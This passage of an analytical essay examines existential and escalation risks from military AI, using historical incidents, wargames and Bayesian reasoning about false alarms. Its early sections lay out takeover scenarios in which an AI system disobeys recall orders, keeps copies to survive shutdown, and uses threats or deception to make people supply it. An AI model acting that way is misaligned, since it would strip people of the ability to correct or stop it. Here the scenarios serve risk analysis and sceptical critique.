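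Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. A drone squadron that ignored its recall order for an hour would probably be one. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction. They leave out disempowerment because it is so uncertain, so their scheme has no obvious place for a world in which people live permanently under machines they cannot overrule. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions would both cover such a world.

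An AI system that commands armed force could not hold power permanently just by disobeying people. Drones need electricity, ammunition and spare parts, and people now provide nearly all of these. A system that seized a thousand drones would have a dangerous force for only a few days before the batteries ran out. To keep its power, the system would need to run factories, mines and power stations without human help, or use threats, payment or deception to get people to run them. It would also need to survive attempts to shut down the computers it runs on, probably by having copies in many places.

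If one country lost control of its military AI, its rivals would still have missiles and aircraft, and strong reasons to use them. A permanent loss of control would therefore have to affect most major powers, either because one system defeated their forces or because they all depended on software with the same fault. People would also have to remain unable to undo it, even after studying the system for centuries.

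An AI system would not have to stay in control permanently to cause an existential catastrophe. One that caused everyone's death in a month and then ran out of electricity would have done so. Such a system would not need factories or long-term supplies, but it would still face the difficulty of killing people everywhere. Nuclear weapons might not be enough, so anyone proposing this scenario has to explain what would kill the survivors.

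Humanity could also be permanently disempowered without a battle. Governments could hand over military decisions to software until switching it off would leave them defenceless against rivals who kept theirs on. They would still have the legal right to take back control but would never dare to use it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that permanent disempowerment could come about gradually, but they stress that delegation alone doesn't prove it. Commanders can still take back control if they keep trained staff, older equipment and the authority to replace the system. The risk therefore depends largely on whether armed forces maintain those alternatives during decades in which they seem to be a waste of money.

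### Seizure of lasting power by a small group

A small group could also use AI to take power and keep it. Unlike the loss-of-control case, this requires AI that keeps following the group's orders. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, calls the worst form "expansionist stable totalitarianism", in which one group imposes its values on the rest of humanity with no possibility of resistance or change. The group might do this through better weapons, mass surveillance or very effective propaganda. Emergency surveillance introduced to stop terrorists from misusing AI might also become permanent.

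Dictators have always depended on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and workers, who can go on strike. Automated forces and factories would remove much of that dependence, which is the best reason to think a future dictatorship might last longer than earlier ones. But dictatorships can also end because the ruler dies, successors quarrel, or a foreign enemy wins. For the regime to be permanent, its machines would have to protect a chosen line of successors, or the dead ruler's instructions, against everyone else. The regime would also have to control the whole world, or at least face no outside power that might one day bring it down, and nobody inside it with enough power to change its aims could ever want to do so.

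A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would last a century on average, longer than the Soviet Union did, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 1 in 23,000. Its yearly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 1,400 for it to have an even chance of lasting that long, and even a thousand years is not permanent. A dictatorship far more durable than any modern one could therefore do terrible harm without counting as an existential catastrophe.

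Martin rates this outcome as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity, and expects somewhat more authoritarian government to be likelier than a permanent world regime. Martin rates war higher in both plausibility and severity. These ratings rest on what the report calls initial intuition and judgement. The 2019 survey of AI-risk researchers behind the report is not much firmer evidence, since the respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 on a seven-point scale.

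### The sceptical case

Yasir Atalan, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objects that extreme scenarios lack a demonstrated mechanism. Many accounts give details of the first step, such as a faulty warning or a program that doesn't follow its instructions, and of the last, in which humanity is ruined. In the steps between, people often simply fail to do anything useful. Officers, governments and rival states have strong reasons to intervene, and all of them would have to fail for such a scenario to happen. Sceptics can add that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite serious crises and false alarms, and that no technology has come close to ending the species.

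On this view, the definitions make matters worse because almost anything can be a risk factor, so an advocate can connect nearly any military program to extinction without showing that the connection is strong. Work on such scenarios also takes time away from outdated target databases, which have already caused the deaths of schoolchildren. Some researchers who take existential risk seriously accept parts of this criticism. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions encourage false alarms. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that many scenarios depend on abilities no AI has demonstrated or on conditions that may never arise, and insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain.

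The usual reply is that past frequency alone is a poor guide to rare outcomes. It can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction, because anyone able to look back will always count zero past cases. The record for nuclear war is also short. If the risk had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war, yet the same yearly risk would make one more likely than not over the next century. For most of those 81 years, people made decisions with little help from AI, so the record may not apply to forces that rely on it more. Grey and Segerie add that societies normally improve safety by learning from disasters, which is impossible after an existential one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue from expected value that if a loss is large enough, even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal.

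The reply is sound, but it doesn't answer Atalan. It shows that a clean record cannot rule out a catastrophe, which is equally true of a made-up catastrophe. The expected-value argument has a similar weakness, because with a large enough loss it can justify almost any precaution against almost any story. Neither argument provides a mechanism for the catastrophe, so that has to come from elsewhere.

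Nuclear weapons already exist, and both sides of the soot dispute agree that enough soot at high altitude would cool the planet. But no one has convincingly explained why the survivors of a nuclear war would never recover. In the other two cases, the harm might well be permanent if the machines could do everything the scenario requires, but no one has shown that a system can supply and defend itself without people, or keep a regime in power for centuries. Atalan's objection is therefore much stronger against these two scenarios than against a catastrophic nuclear war. It is weakest against the early steps, where researchers can already test how officers respond to a false warning or whether a headquarters can still work with its AI switched off.

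## From a battlefield accident to a crisis between states

Atalan objects that extreme scenarios skip the intermediate steps. Those steps are easier to study in smaller incidents, because armed rivals have often hurt each other by accident. An accident can become a crisis in five steps: an unintended attack, its detection, the victim's judgement of intent, the attacker's explanation, and the victim's choice to retaliate or hold back. Suppose that state A's autonomous patrol boat, guarding a disputed strait, fires on a fisheries vessel from state B and kills six of its crew, although nobody in A ordered the attack.

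### The attack and its detection

The boat may have mistaken a winch for a gun, which would be an ordinary targeting error. Or it may have followed its instructions exactly and done something no sensible captain would have done. Human crews can act on loose guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", an example from CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). An autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer suit the situation, and commanders can't foresee everything that might happen in a contested strait. Language models have become much better at interpreting loose guidance since 2021, but the software on a small boat is usually far simpler.

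Some accidents of this sort are probably unavoidable. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes normal accidents theory, which holds that complex and tightly coupled systems will sometimes fail however careful their operators are. In a tightly coupled system, a small fault can spread quickly, so someone at the top needs the authority to stop it. But when the system is also complex, only people close to the equipment understand the fault well enough to respond. No organisation can fully meet both needs. The theory gives a reason to expect accidents with military AI, but does not predict how many.

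B will probably learn of the attack within minutes, from a distress call. A may take longer, because an uncrewed boat that has lost its data link can't report that it has fired. A's leaders may first hear of the attack from B. If they deny it in good faith and have to correct themselves the next day, B will have less reason to believe what they say afterward.

### The judgement of intent

B can see what the boat did but not why. Payne, a researcher who simulated crises between language models, built this problem into his rules. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* quotes those rules, under which an accident sometimes replaces a player's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that player knows it was an accident.

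In a real crisis, B's analysts would check whether the target had any military value, whether A's other forces had moved, and whether the boat kept firing. With a crewed ship, they could also listen for a radioed order to fire, and they would know that a captain who fired without one risked a court martial. They may have neither of these clues when the boat is autonomous.

Software can also make an accident look deliberate. If A has installed the same faulty update on 30 boats, three of them might fire on the same morning in different places. Three human captains would be unlikely to make the same mistake within hours of each other, so B would have good reason to suspect a coordinated attack.

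AI makes intent harder to judge mainly when faulty behaviour is coherent enough to look deliberate. If a single uncrewed boat fires once at a worthless target and then sails in circles, it looks more like a malfunction than if a crewed ship had done the same.

### "The machine did it"

A now tells B that its software failed. A risks almost nothing by saying this, and a state that had attacked on purpose might well say it too. Suppose B thinks the chance of a deliberate attack is 50%. B also believes that A would certainly claim an accident if there had been one, and would do so with 80% probability after a deliberate attack. The claim should then lower B's estimate only from 50% to about 44%.

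Evidence that a guilty state would be reluctant to provide can reassure B more than a sincere statement can. In an invented example, A would open the boat's records to foreign inspectors after half of all genuine accidents but only one in ten deliberate attacks. An offer to open them should then lower B's estimate of the probability that the incident was deliberate from 44% to about 14%.

Video and sensor logs might show that the software labelled the winch as a gun. If A had stored a digital fingerprint of each log with a neutral country, it could also show that nobody had altered the logs afterwards. But the logs would not reveal a spoken order to load loose targeting rules that morning. Similarly, the code that Ukrainian investigators found in Russian drones couldn't show what the operators had hoped to hit.

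Even if A is innocent, it also has reason to keep the records secret, because B could use them to learn how the boat recognises targets and how to fool it. Engineers may not know why a neural network made a particular mistake. The most convincing demonstration might be to run the same software on the same scene and watch it fail again, but B would have to trust that the software was the same.

Even a proven malfunction would not settle who was responsible, because somebody chose to send an armed boat into a crowded strait. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* observes that autonomous weapons could fail in unforeseen ways that the usual methods of assigning responsibility don't handle well. B's government may reasonably hold A accountable for taking that risk, even if it doesn't think A wanted anyone to die.

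B can use the explanation without believing it. If neither government wants a war, both can blame a faulty machine. B can demand compensation and the withdrawal of the boats, and A can agree without punishing an officer whom its public might regard as a hero. But being able to blame a machine could also tempt A to test B's resolve with an attack that it planned to call a malfunction.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

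On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The airliner had just left an airport that Iran's air force also used.

The ship carried Aegis, a highly automated air-defence system, but people made the decision to fire. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed, while sailors reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's inquiry blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The displays also made altitude hard to follow, because the large screens did not show it and sailors had to compare changing numbers on small ones.

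American officials first said, wrongly, that the aircraft had been descending and was outside its commercial corridor. The inquiry later contradicted both claims, partly from the ship's recorded data. An automated system's records can therefore be used to correct false human testimony, but in this case the United States held the recordings and the correction came weeks later.

Iran called the attack deliberate and never accepted the American explanation, yet it did not openly strike back. It had been at war with Iraq for almost eight years, its forces were exhausted, and it had lost several ships to the US Navy in a single day that April. Two weeks after the shootdown, it accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think the attack hastened that decision by convincing Iran's leaders that the United States would do anything to stop them from winning. Iran sued at the International Court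 of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The two governments hardly trusted each other, and the escalation stopped because Iran was weak and had a chance to end its war with Iraq.

### The embassy in Belgrade and the missile in Pakistan

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Serbia, a database error led an American bomber to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said that it had meant to bomb a Yugoslav arms agency, and that its maps and databases showed the embassy at an old address. China did not believe this. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military talks.

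The crisis still faded within months. The United States apologised and paid compensation, and China had much to lose because it was negotiating to join the World Trade Organization and was far weaker at sea and in the air. Rising Powers Initiative lists the bombing among several confrontations that the two countries survived, including the 2001 collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, which killed the Chinese pilot, but warns that the danger of a crisis may be growing.

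India's missile misfire in 2022 is closer to the hypothetical patrol boat incident, because both countries had nuclear weapons and nobody meant to fire. On March 9, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile took off during maintenance, flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day. India admitted the launch only on March 11, called it a technical malfunction and expressed regret.

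Pakistan called the explanation simplistic and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. In August, India's air force dismissed three officers after its own inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures. The official account had changed from a technical fault to human error in five months. With AI in the system, an honest investigation could easily take longer, and its findings could change more often.

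The incident did not escalate mainly because the missile did so little damage. Pakistan's air defences also tracked it for several minutes and could see that it was alone, and the two countries were not in a military crisis that week. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something seemed amiss. If that is right, a few minutes of human doubt helped prevent a retaliatory launch. Escalation would have been much harder to avoid if the missile had carried a live warhead and landed during the air clashes of February 2019.

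In all three cases the victim rejected or openly doubted the attacker's explanation, and none led to war. That weakens the common worry that states will go to war because they don't believe a machine was at fault. Belief seems to have mattered less than casualties, timing, and what each government stood to lose. But Iran and China were much weaker than the United States, and nobody died in Pakistan, so we can infer little from these cases about how equally powerful rivals would react if an accident killed dozens of soldiers during a crisis.

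### Lin-Greenberg's argument and its critics

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) that leaders keep control in a crisis and usually find a way to avoid war. Theories of inadvertent war usually assume instead that chance or military momentum takes control away from them. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet air defences shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and President Kennedy chose not to retaliate. When a drone from an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers in January 2024, the United States did not go to war with Iran.

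According to the full essay in Foreign Affairs, leaders manage this by limiting the damage they do, warning the other side in advance, or acting in ways that both governments can keep quiet. After Iran's large missile and drone attack of April 2024, Israel hit a single radar, which Iran could play down at home. Each side needs an outcome that it can present as a success. Lin-Greenberg concedes that satellites and phones now make secrecy harder, and that leaders can misjudge the other side's limits. When Israel struck Iran's embassy compound in Damascus that April, it had expected only a minor response.

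Lin-Greenberg's examples include Israel and Iran, which stepped back after exchanging strikes in April 2024. Israel then launched a major attack on Iran in June 2025, and the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. Governments started both wars on purpose, which supports his main claim. But the sequence also shows that restraint after one incident may only postpone a war. He himself notes that such exchanges create new unwritten rules that push relations up the escalation ladder.

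Pottinger and Turpin (2024) go further, arguing that a military mishap may be a pretext for war but not a cause. But according to StratNews Global, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University considers an accidental "war of chance" the most likely danger over Taiwan. He argues that policy can deter deliberate wars more easily than it can remove the risk of miscalculation.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "cause". If a mishap gives a government that already wants a war its best excuse, Pottinger and Turpin would blame the government. But the mishap still matters to someone trying to prevent the war if the government would otherwise have waited, perhaps forever. Lin-Greenberg has the stronger historical argument, but all his remedies take time. Kennedy had hours to decide about the spy plane, and Iran spent nearly two weeks announcing that it would attack.

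### Experiments on accidents and blame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, faced an accident like the patrol boat's. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faced many small vessels of the Chinese maritime militia. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. The game's designers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire killed Chinese militia members.

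All the teams learned that the weapon had not worked as intended. Some were told that China was trying to escalate, and others that it was content with the status quo, and this affected what they did next. Earlier in the game, the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had not significantly affected the rules the teams recommended. The result fits the historical cases, in which the rival's wider aims mattered more than the details of the machine. But the players represented the side that had made the mistake and knew it was one, so the game can't show whether the victim would have believed them.

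In early 2023 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran another set of randomised crisis games, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*. They varied how much AI the rival great power had adopted and what players knew about it. These changes had no observable effect on strategy, and players continued to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. Both experiments are mild evidence against the idea that AI by itself makes people reckless. However, they tested people who had time to deliberate, so they don't show how automated forces would behave in contact with each other.

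Experiments on blame bear more directly on whether people accept a machine as the culprit. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including causation and blame. When they explained their answers, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20% mentioned the system's autonomy.

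If the same were true between states, A's excuse might work better than the historical cases suggest. But the participants had no grievance against the user, and they knew from the story what he had asked for. A victim of military force has to guess what the order was and may already hate the country that gave it.

Studies with military scenarios have mostly asked people about their own side's weapons. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) varied the level of autonomy to see how much Americans blame drone operators for a mistake that kills civilians. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting risks affected support for such weapons similarly in all four countries,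 and that whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

In the most useful experiment, researchers would tell people that a foreign weapon had killed soldiers from their country, vary whether a person or a machine had made the mistake, and ask whether their country should retaliate. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with senior officials. Predictions about public anger at a foreign machine are mostly guesses for now.

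### How two automated systems can drive each other

A flash war is fighting that escalates through the interaction of automated systems faster than people can intervene. It removes the pauses that Lin-Greenberg's argument relies on. For example, state A's patrol boats might automatically jam any radar that locks on to them, while state B's boats treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire at its source. A's boats then automatically return fire. Each rule could look sensible to the navy that wrote it, but neither navy can test its rules against the other's, which are secret.

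Whether the fighting grows depends on how strongly each side replies. If each side answers every shot with 1.5 shots on average, one shot leads to about 58 shots in the tenth reply. If one side instead answers each shot with half a shot on average, while the other still answers with 1.5, the fighting dies out, because 1.5 × 0.5 is less than 1. One side's restraint can therefore stop the escalation, but only if it outweighs the other side's aggression.

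The speed of the replies determines who can change those numbers. If each reply takes a day, the two governments have ten days to order their forces to stop, but if each takes 30 seconds, all ten are over in five minutes, before officials can reach most ministers by telephone.

The risk is greatest where defenders have already had to automate. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, notes that waiting for a human decision would cause critical delays in cyber and electronic defence, and that some missile defences can run fully automatically. A missile defence that shoots down only incoming missiles should not cause escalation to spiral by itself, but the danger rises if the system can also attack the launcher.

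### The 2010 stock market crash

The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

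According to that report, an investment fund used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders' programs bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster into a market with few real buyers.

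The exchange then halted trading in those contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a penny.

The analogy holds for the basic mechanism. Each program followed a rule that made some sense on its own, and none was programmed to crash the market. One program's output became another's input, and the loop ran faster than people could follow. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he never meant to fulfil. A third country or an armed group could similarly try to start a flash war by feeding false signals to both sides.

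The comparison does not extend to how the crash ended. The two navies share no institution that could halt the fighting as an exchange halts trading, and neither would let an outsider install a switch that turned off its defences. A sinking also can't be cancelled the way a trade can. After the crash, bargain hunters had a reason to buy as soon as they noticed that prices made no sense, but a navy that sees no sense in the fighting may still fear losing its fleet if it stops first.

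Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Traders can send almost unlimited orders, each in thousandths of a second, but a missile may need minutes to arrive, and a boat carries only a few. Patrol boats in an automated clash would run out of ammunition. Cyber attacks lack these physical limits, so they resemble trading more closely. A state can also give its own forces a version of the five-second halt, for example by having boats stop after three shots until a person renews their permission. But a rival who knows this rule may wait until the boats have fired their three shots and then attack.

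### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes the best-known wargame of such a conflict. The game set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future East Asia where both sides had large autonomous forces. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and changed the settings to signal resolve.

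According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the United States' first move was a cyber attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States then held exercises near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences fully automatic, but China only watched. China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.

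China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent submarine-hunting aircraft, China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China responded with a mass missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. When play stopped, the American side was considering an attack on China's carriers.

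RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm things down. The players' moves give only limited support to the emphasis on speed. The largest escalations happened because players misread an odd blockade or assumed that destroying uncrewed vehicles was safe. Machines made those mistakes easier to make, but the players had time to think.

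RAND also examined how escalation depends on whether people or machines make decisions and which of them are exposed to attack. Escalation was least likely when people made decisions and machines were exposed, because commanders could intervene and there was little pressure to avenge losses. It was most likely when these roles were reversed. The American and Japanese forces were closer to the safer arrangement, and China's were closer to the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement put the allies at a military disadvantage because they kept reacting to China's moves.

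RAND's single exploratory game can show how a crisis might escalate, but not how likely that is. There was no matching game without autonomous forces, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from AI and how much from the scenario, which began with China trying to impose its will on the region. The randomised games at CSIS were better designed to isolate an effect of AI, and they showed no effect. But RAND's players actually used autonomous forces, so the game has some value as a warning about mistakes planners might not think of.

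### How far off a flash war is

Some Chinese military writers expect a "singularity" in warfare, a point at which combat becomes too fast for the human brain and commanders must hand most decisions to machines. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre considers such a shift unlikely in the near or even the medium term. He thinks small swarms will soon be common but coordinated swarms across a whole battlefield are "likely decades away, if at all". He doesn't put much weight on dates, and compares today's forecasters to people in 1913 trying to imagine the bomber fleets of the Second World War.

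Events since then mostly fit his forecast. Drones that choose their own targets have reached the battlefield in Ukraine, and the reported swarms have stayed small. AI has improved faster than many people expected, which is a reason to be cautious about "decades", but armies still need years to buy equipment, train units and learn to trust new tactics.

A flash war could happen before that larger change. Two groups of armed boats with badly matched rules could fight one in a single strait while people still ran the rest of both navies. It would probably end within minutes, when the boats had fired all their missiles. The two governments would then have to judge each other's intentions as they would after any accident, but with many more dead and with records that neither side wanted to share.

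## From conventional fighting to nuclear use

If a clash between patrol boats grew into a war between two nuclear powers, the war could turn nuclear without either government planning it. Conventional or cyber attacks could damage equipment that also serves the victim's nuclear forces, and the victim could mistake this for the start of a disarming strike. A warning system could also falsely report a nuclear attack. AI could make both mistakes more likely, though it might also help people catch false warnings.

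### When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment

Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they never meant to take. His example was NATO's northern flank. The Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines on the Kola Peninsula, near Norway, along with attack submarines and airfields that NATO would have wanted to destroy early in a war. A NATO crew hunting an attack submarine might have sunk a missile submarine by mistake. After several such losses, Moscow could have concluded that NATO was destroying the Soviet ability to retaliate, even if NATO only wanted to protect its convoys.

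Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, bases or communications. SIPRI's June 2025 study of military AI and nuclear escalation gives examples. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. American early-warning satellites look for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and their data can trigger missile defences. As an article in War on the Rocks explains, if the satellites served only nuclear forces, an enemy's only reason to attack them would be to prepare for nuclear war. Because they also help to shoot down conventional missiles, an enemy might attack them just to win a conventional battle, and the victim may not be able to tell which aim the enemy has.

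*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. Suppose state A blinds two of state B's early-warning satellites so that B can't see A's conventional missiles coming.

- Crisis instability: B fears that it will lose its nuclear missiles unless it fires them soon.
- Misinterpreted warning: B's missiles are safe, but B takes the blinding as a sign that A is about to use nuclear weapons. B might threaten nuclear use, or carry out a limited strike, to make A stop.
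- Damage-limitation window: B has planned to destroy as many of A's nuclear weapons as it can if the war turns nuclear. It needs its sensors for that, so it may feel that it has to act before it loses more of them.

Acton later stressed that he does not think the United States could disarm Russia or China. Misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window can lead to escalation even if both sides could certainly retaliate. Leaders only have to be reluctant to give up their damage-limitation plans, perhaps because they don't know how badly those plans would work. A secure second-strike capability, which Horowitz sees as the main source of caution about AI, therefore gives less protection against these two risks.

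New weapons can create new targets. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives the example of long-range hypersonic gliders. They fly too low for most missile-warning radars to pick up, but satellites can detect their launch. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, it would therefore have a reason to attack Russian warning satellites, which may previously have had no role in conventional war. Acton also notes that the United States reduced the number of spare systems in its nuclear command network after the Cold War to save money, so each loss now matters more.

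Cyber operations are ambiguous in another way, because an intruder has to break into B's network whether the aim is to read messages or to shut the network down. Acton warns that a state could mistake spying on its early-warning system for a destructive attack. An AI cyber agent ordered to follow useful data from one computer to the next could enter an early-warning system that its operators had not chosen as a target.

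Nearly all the participants in the early debate were American, which was a weakness because the danger depends on how the victim sees the attack. Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues added Russian and Chinese views.

### How targeting software could choose a nuclear system

Suppose a program ranks communications sites by how much radio traffic passes through them, since a busy site probably coordinates many units. The top-ranked site is a relay station that carries orders for air-defence units but would also carry launch orders for mobile nuclear missiles, which the ranking doesn't consider. The software has identified the station correctly and may also have correctly predicted the effect on air defences. The commander who approves the strike hits the intended target, so a nuclear response would be inadvertent escalation rather than accidental escalation.

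The program's database may not record the station's nuclear role, because states hide how they send launch orders. If the database does record it, someone still has to decide how much that role should lower the station's rank. That depends on what the opponent would believe about the strike, which can change from one day to the next. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, which enough data can solve, from mysteries, such as an opponent's intentions or resolve. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land far better than it can predict how a government will react to losing a relay station.

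A no-strike list protects sites already recognised as sensitive, but it may not prevent cumulative damage to other sites. If B has ten warning radars and a program recommends striking six of them over four days, each for a good local reason, B will see that it has lost most of its warning network, even though the officer approving each strike sees only an ordinary air-defence target.

Human planners can make the same mistakes, and Posen's example involved no AI. Acton also writes that China, Russia and the United States are developing conventional war plans that include attacks on shared command systems, so commanders might knowingly choose many of these targets. AI mainly lets planners select targets faster and in greater numbers, so the few specialists in an enemy's nuclear communications may be unable to examine every one.

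Software could also help those specialists by comparing every proposed target with a list of sensitive sites and keeping a running total of the damage to the enemy's warning network. But intelligence agencies may not want to put what they know about a rival's launch orders into a system with more than 100,000 users.

### Recent attacks on nuclear-related targets

Conventional attacks on nuclear-related equipment have already happened. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. After Ukrainian drones attacked two radar stations in May 2024, American officials said they were concerned that Russia might see the attacks as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, but a Ukrainian official said that Russia used the radars to monitor Ukrainian weapons. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 explicitly includes drones among the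 air attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons, but its responses have been conventional.

In May 2025, Indian BrahMos cruise missiles hit the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. SIPRI's Matt Korda said strikes on nuclear-related sites and third-party disinformation had risked turning the conflict into a nuclear crisis (defence-industry.eu, *SIPRI report highlights growing nuclear threat as modernisation accelerates*).

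The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) uses the Indian strike as an example of how autonomous weapons with AI targeting could provoke nuclear retaliation. The strike illustrates entanglement well, but it is a poor example of AI escalation because the evidence that AI played a part is weak. Su and colleagues say that the missiles had AI-based guidance, but their source is a Pakistani institute. Even if they are right, people may have chosen the targets to which the software steered the missiles.

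Neither conflict went nuclear. In *Pathways to Disaster*, a report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies written before the radar strikes, van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs (2023) judged that entanglement had raised the risk of inadvertent escalation in Ukraine only to a limited extent. They gave more weight to the damage that sanctions and attacks had done to Russia's command systems.

These cases suggest that a few attacks on shared equipment are not enough to cause nuclear use. But Russia knows that Ukraine cannot follow an attack on a radar with a nuclear strike, and India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on the day of the Nur Khan strike. Acton worries most about a larger war in which two major nuclear powers attack each other's satellites and radars, and no such war has taken place.

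### Two false alarms

A false warning can cause a nuclear crisis without any attack. On the night of September 26, 1983, the Soviet Oko satellites reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov reported this warning as a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov drew on information that the warning software did not use. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He knew the satellite system was new, and he had doubts about its reliability. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. Engineers could have written a rule about the number of missiles into the software, but only if they had foreseen the problem.

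None of this was proof, and Petrov later put the odds that he was right at about even. He also had no authority to launch, and his superiors would probably have wanted radar confirmation, so some specialists doubt that war was as close as popular accounts suggest.

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack, as did screens at the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber force. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Officers then contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected a missile. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer.

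The officers solved the problem within minutes because they could check the display against the sensors that were supposed to supply its data. The agreement between several headquarters did not confirm anything, since they were all looking at output from the same computer.

### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an alarm should change a leader's mind. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If p is the chance of an attack that day before anyone hears an alarm, then:

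P(attack | alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p))

On an ordinary day, p might be one in a million. A million such days would include one attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm therefore means about a 1% chance of attack. In a severe crisis, p might rise to one in 1,000. A million such days would include 1,000 attacks, of which the detector would catch 990, and still about 100 false alarms. The same alarm now means about a 91% chance of attack.

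| Situation | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day, p is 1 in a million | 1% |
| Crisis, p is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, but p is really 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, p is 1 in 1,000, and false alarms come ten times as often | 50% |
| Ordinary day, two independent detectors both raise the alarm | 99% |
| Ordinary day, two detectors, one in ten false alarms fools both | 9% |

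False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis because leaders then have good reason to believe them. Petrov had to judge one less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very bad. The 91% depends on an estimate of p, for which there are no statistics. If leaders believe that p is one in 1,000 but the true figure is much lower, they may act on a 91% chance of attack when the real chance is 9%.

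### Why a better test score may not help

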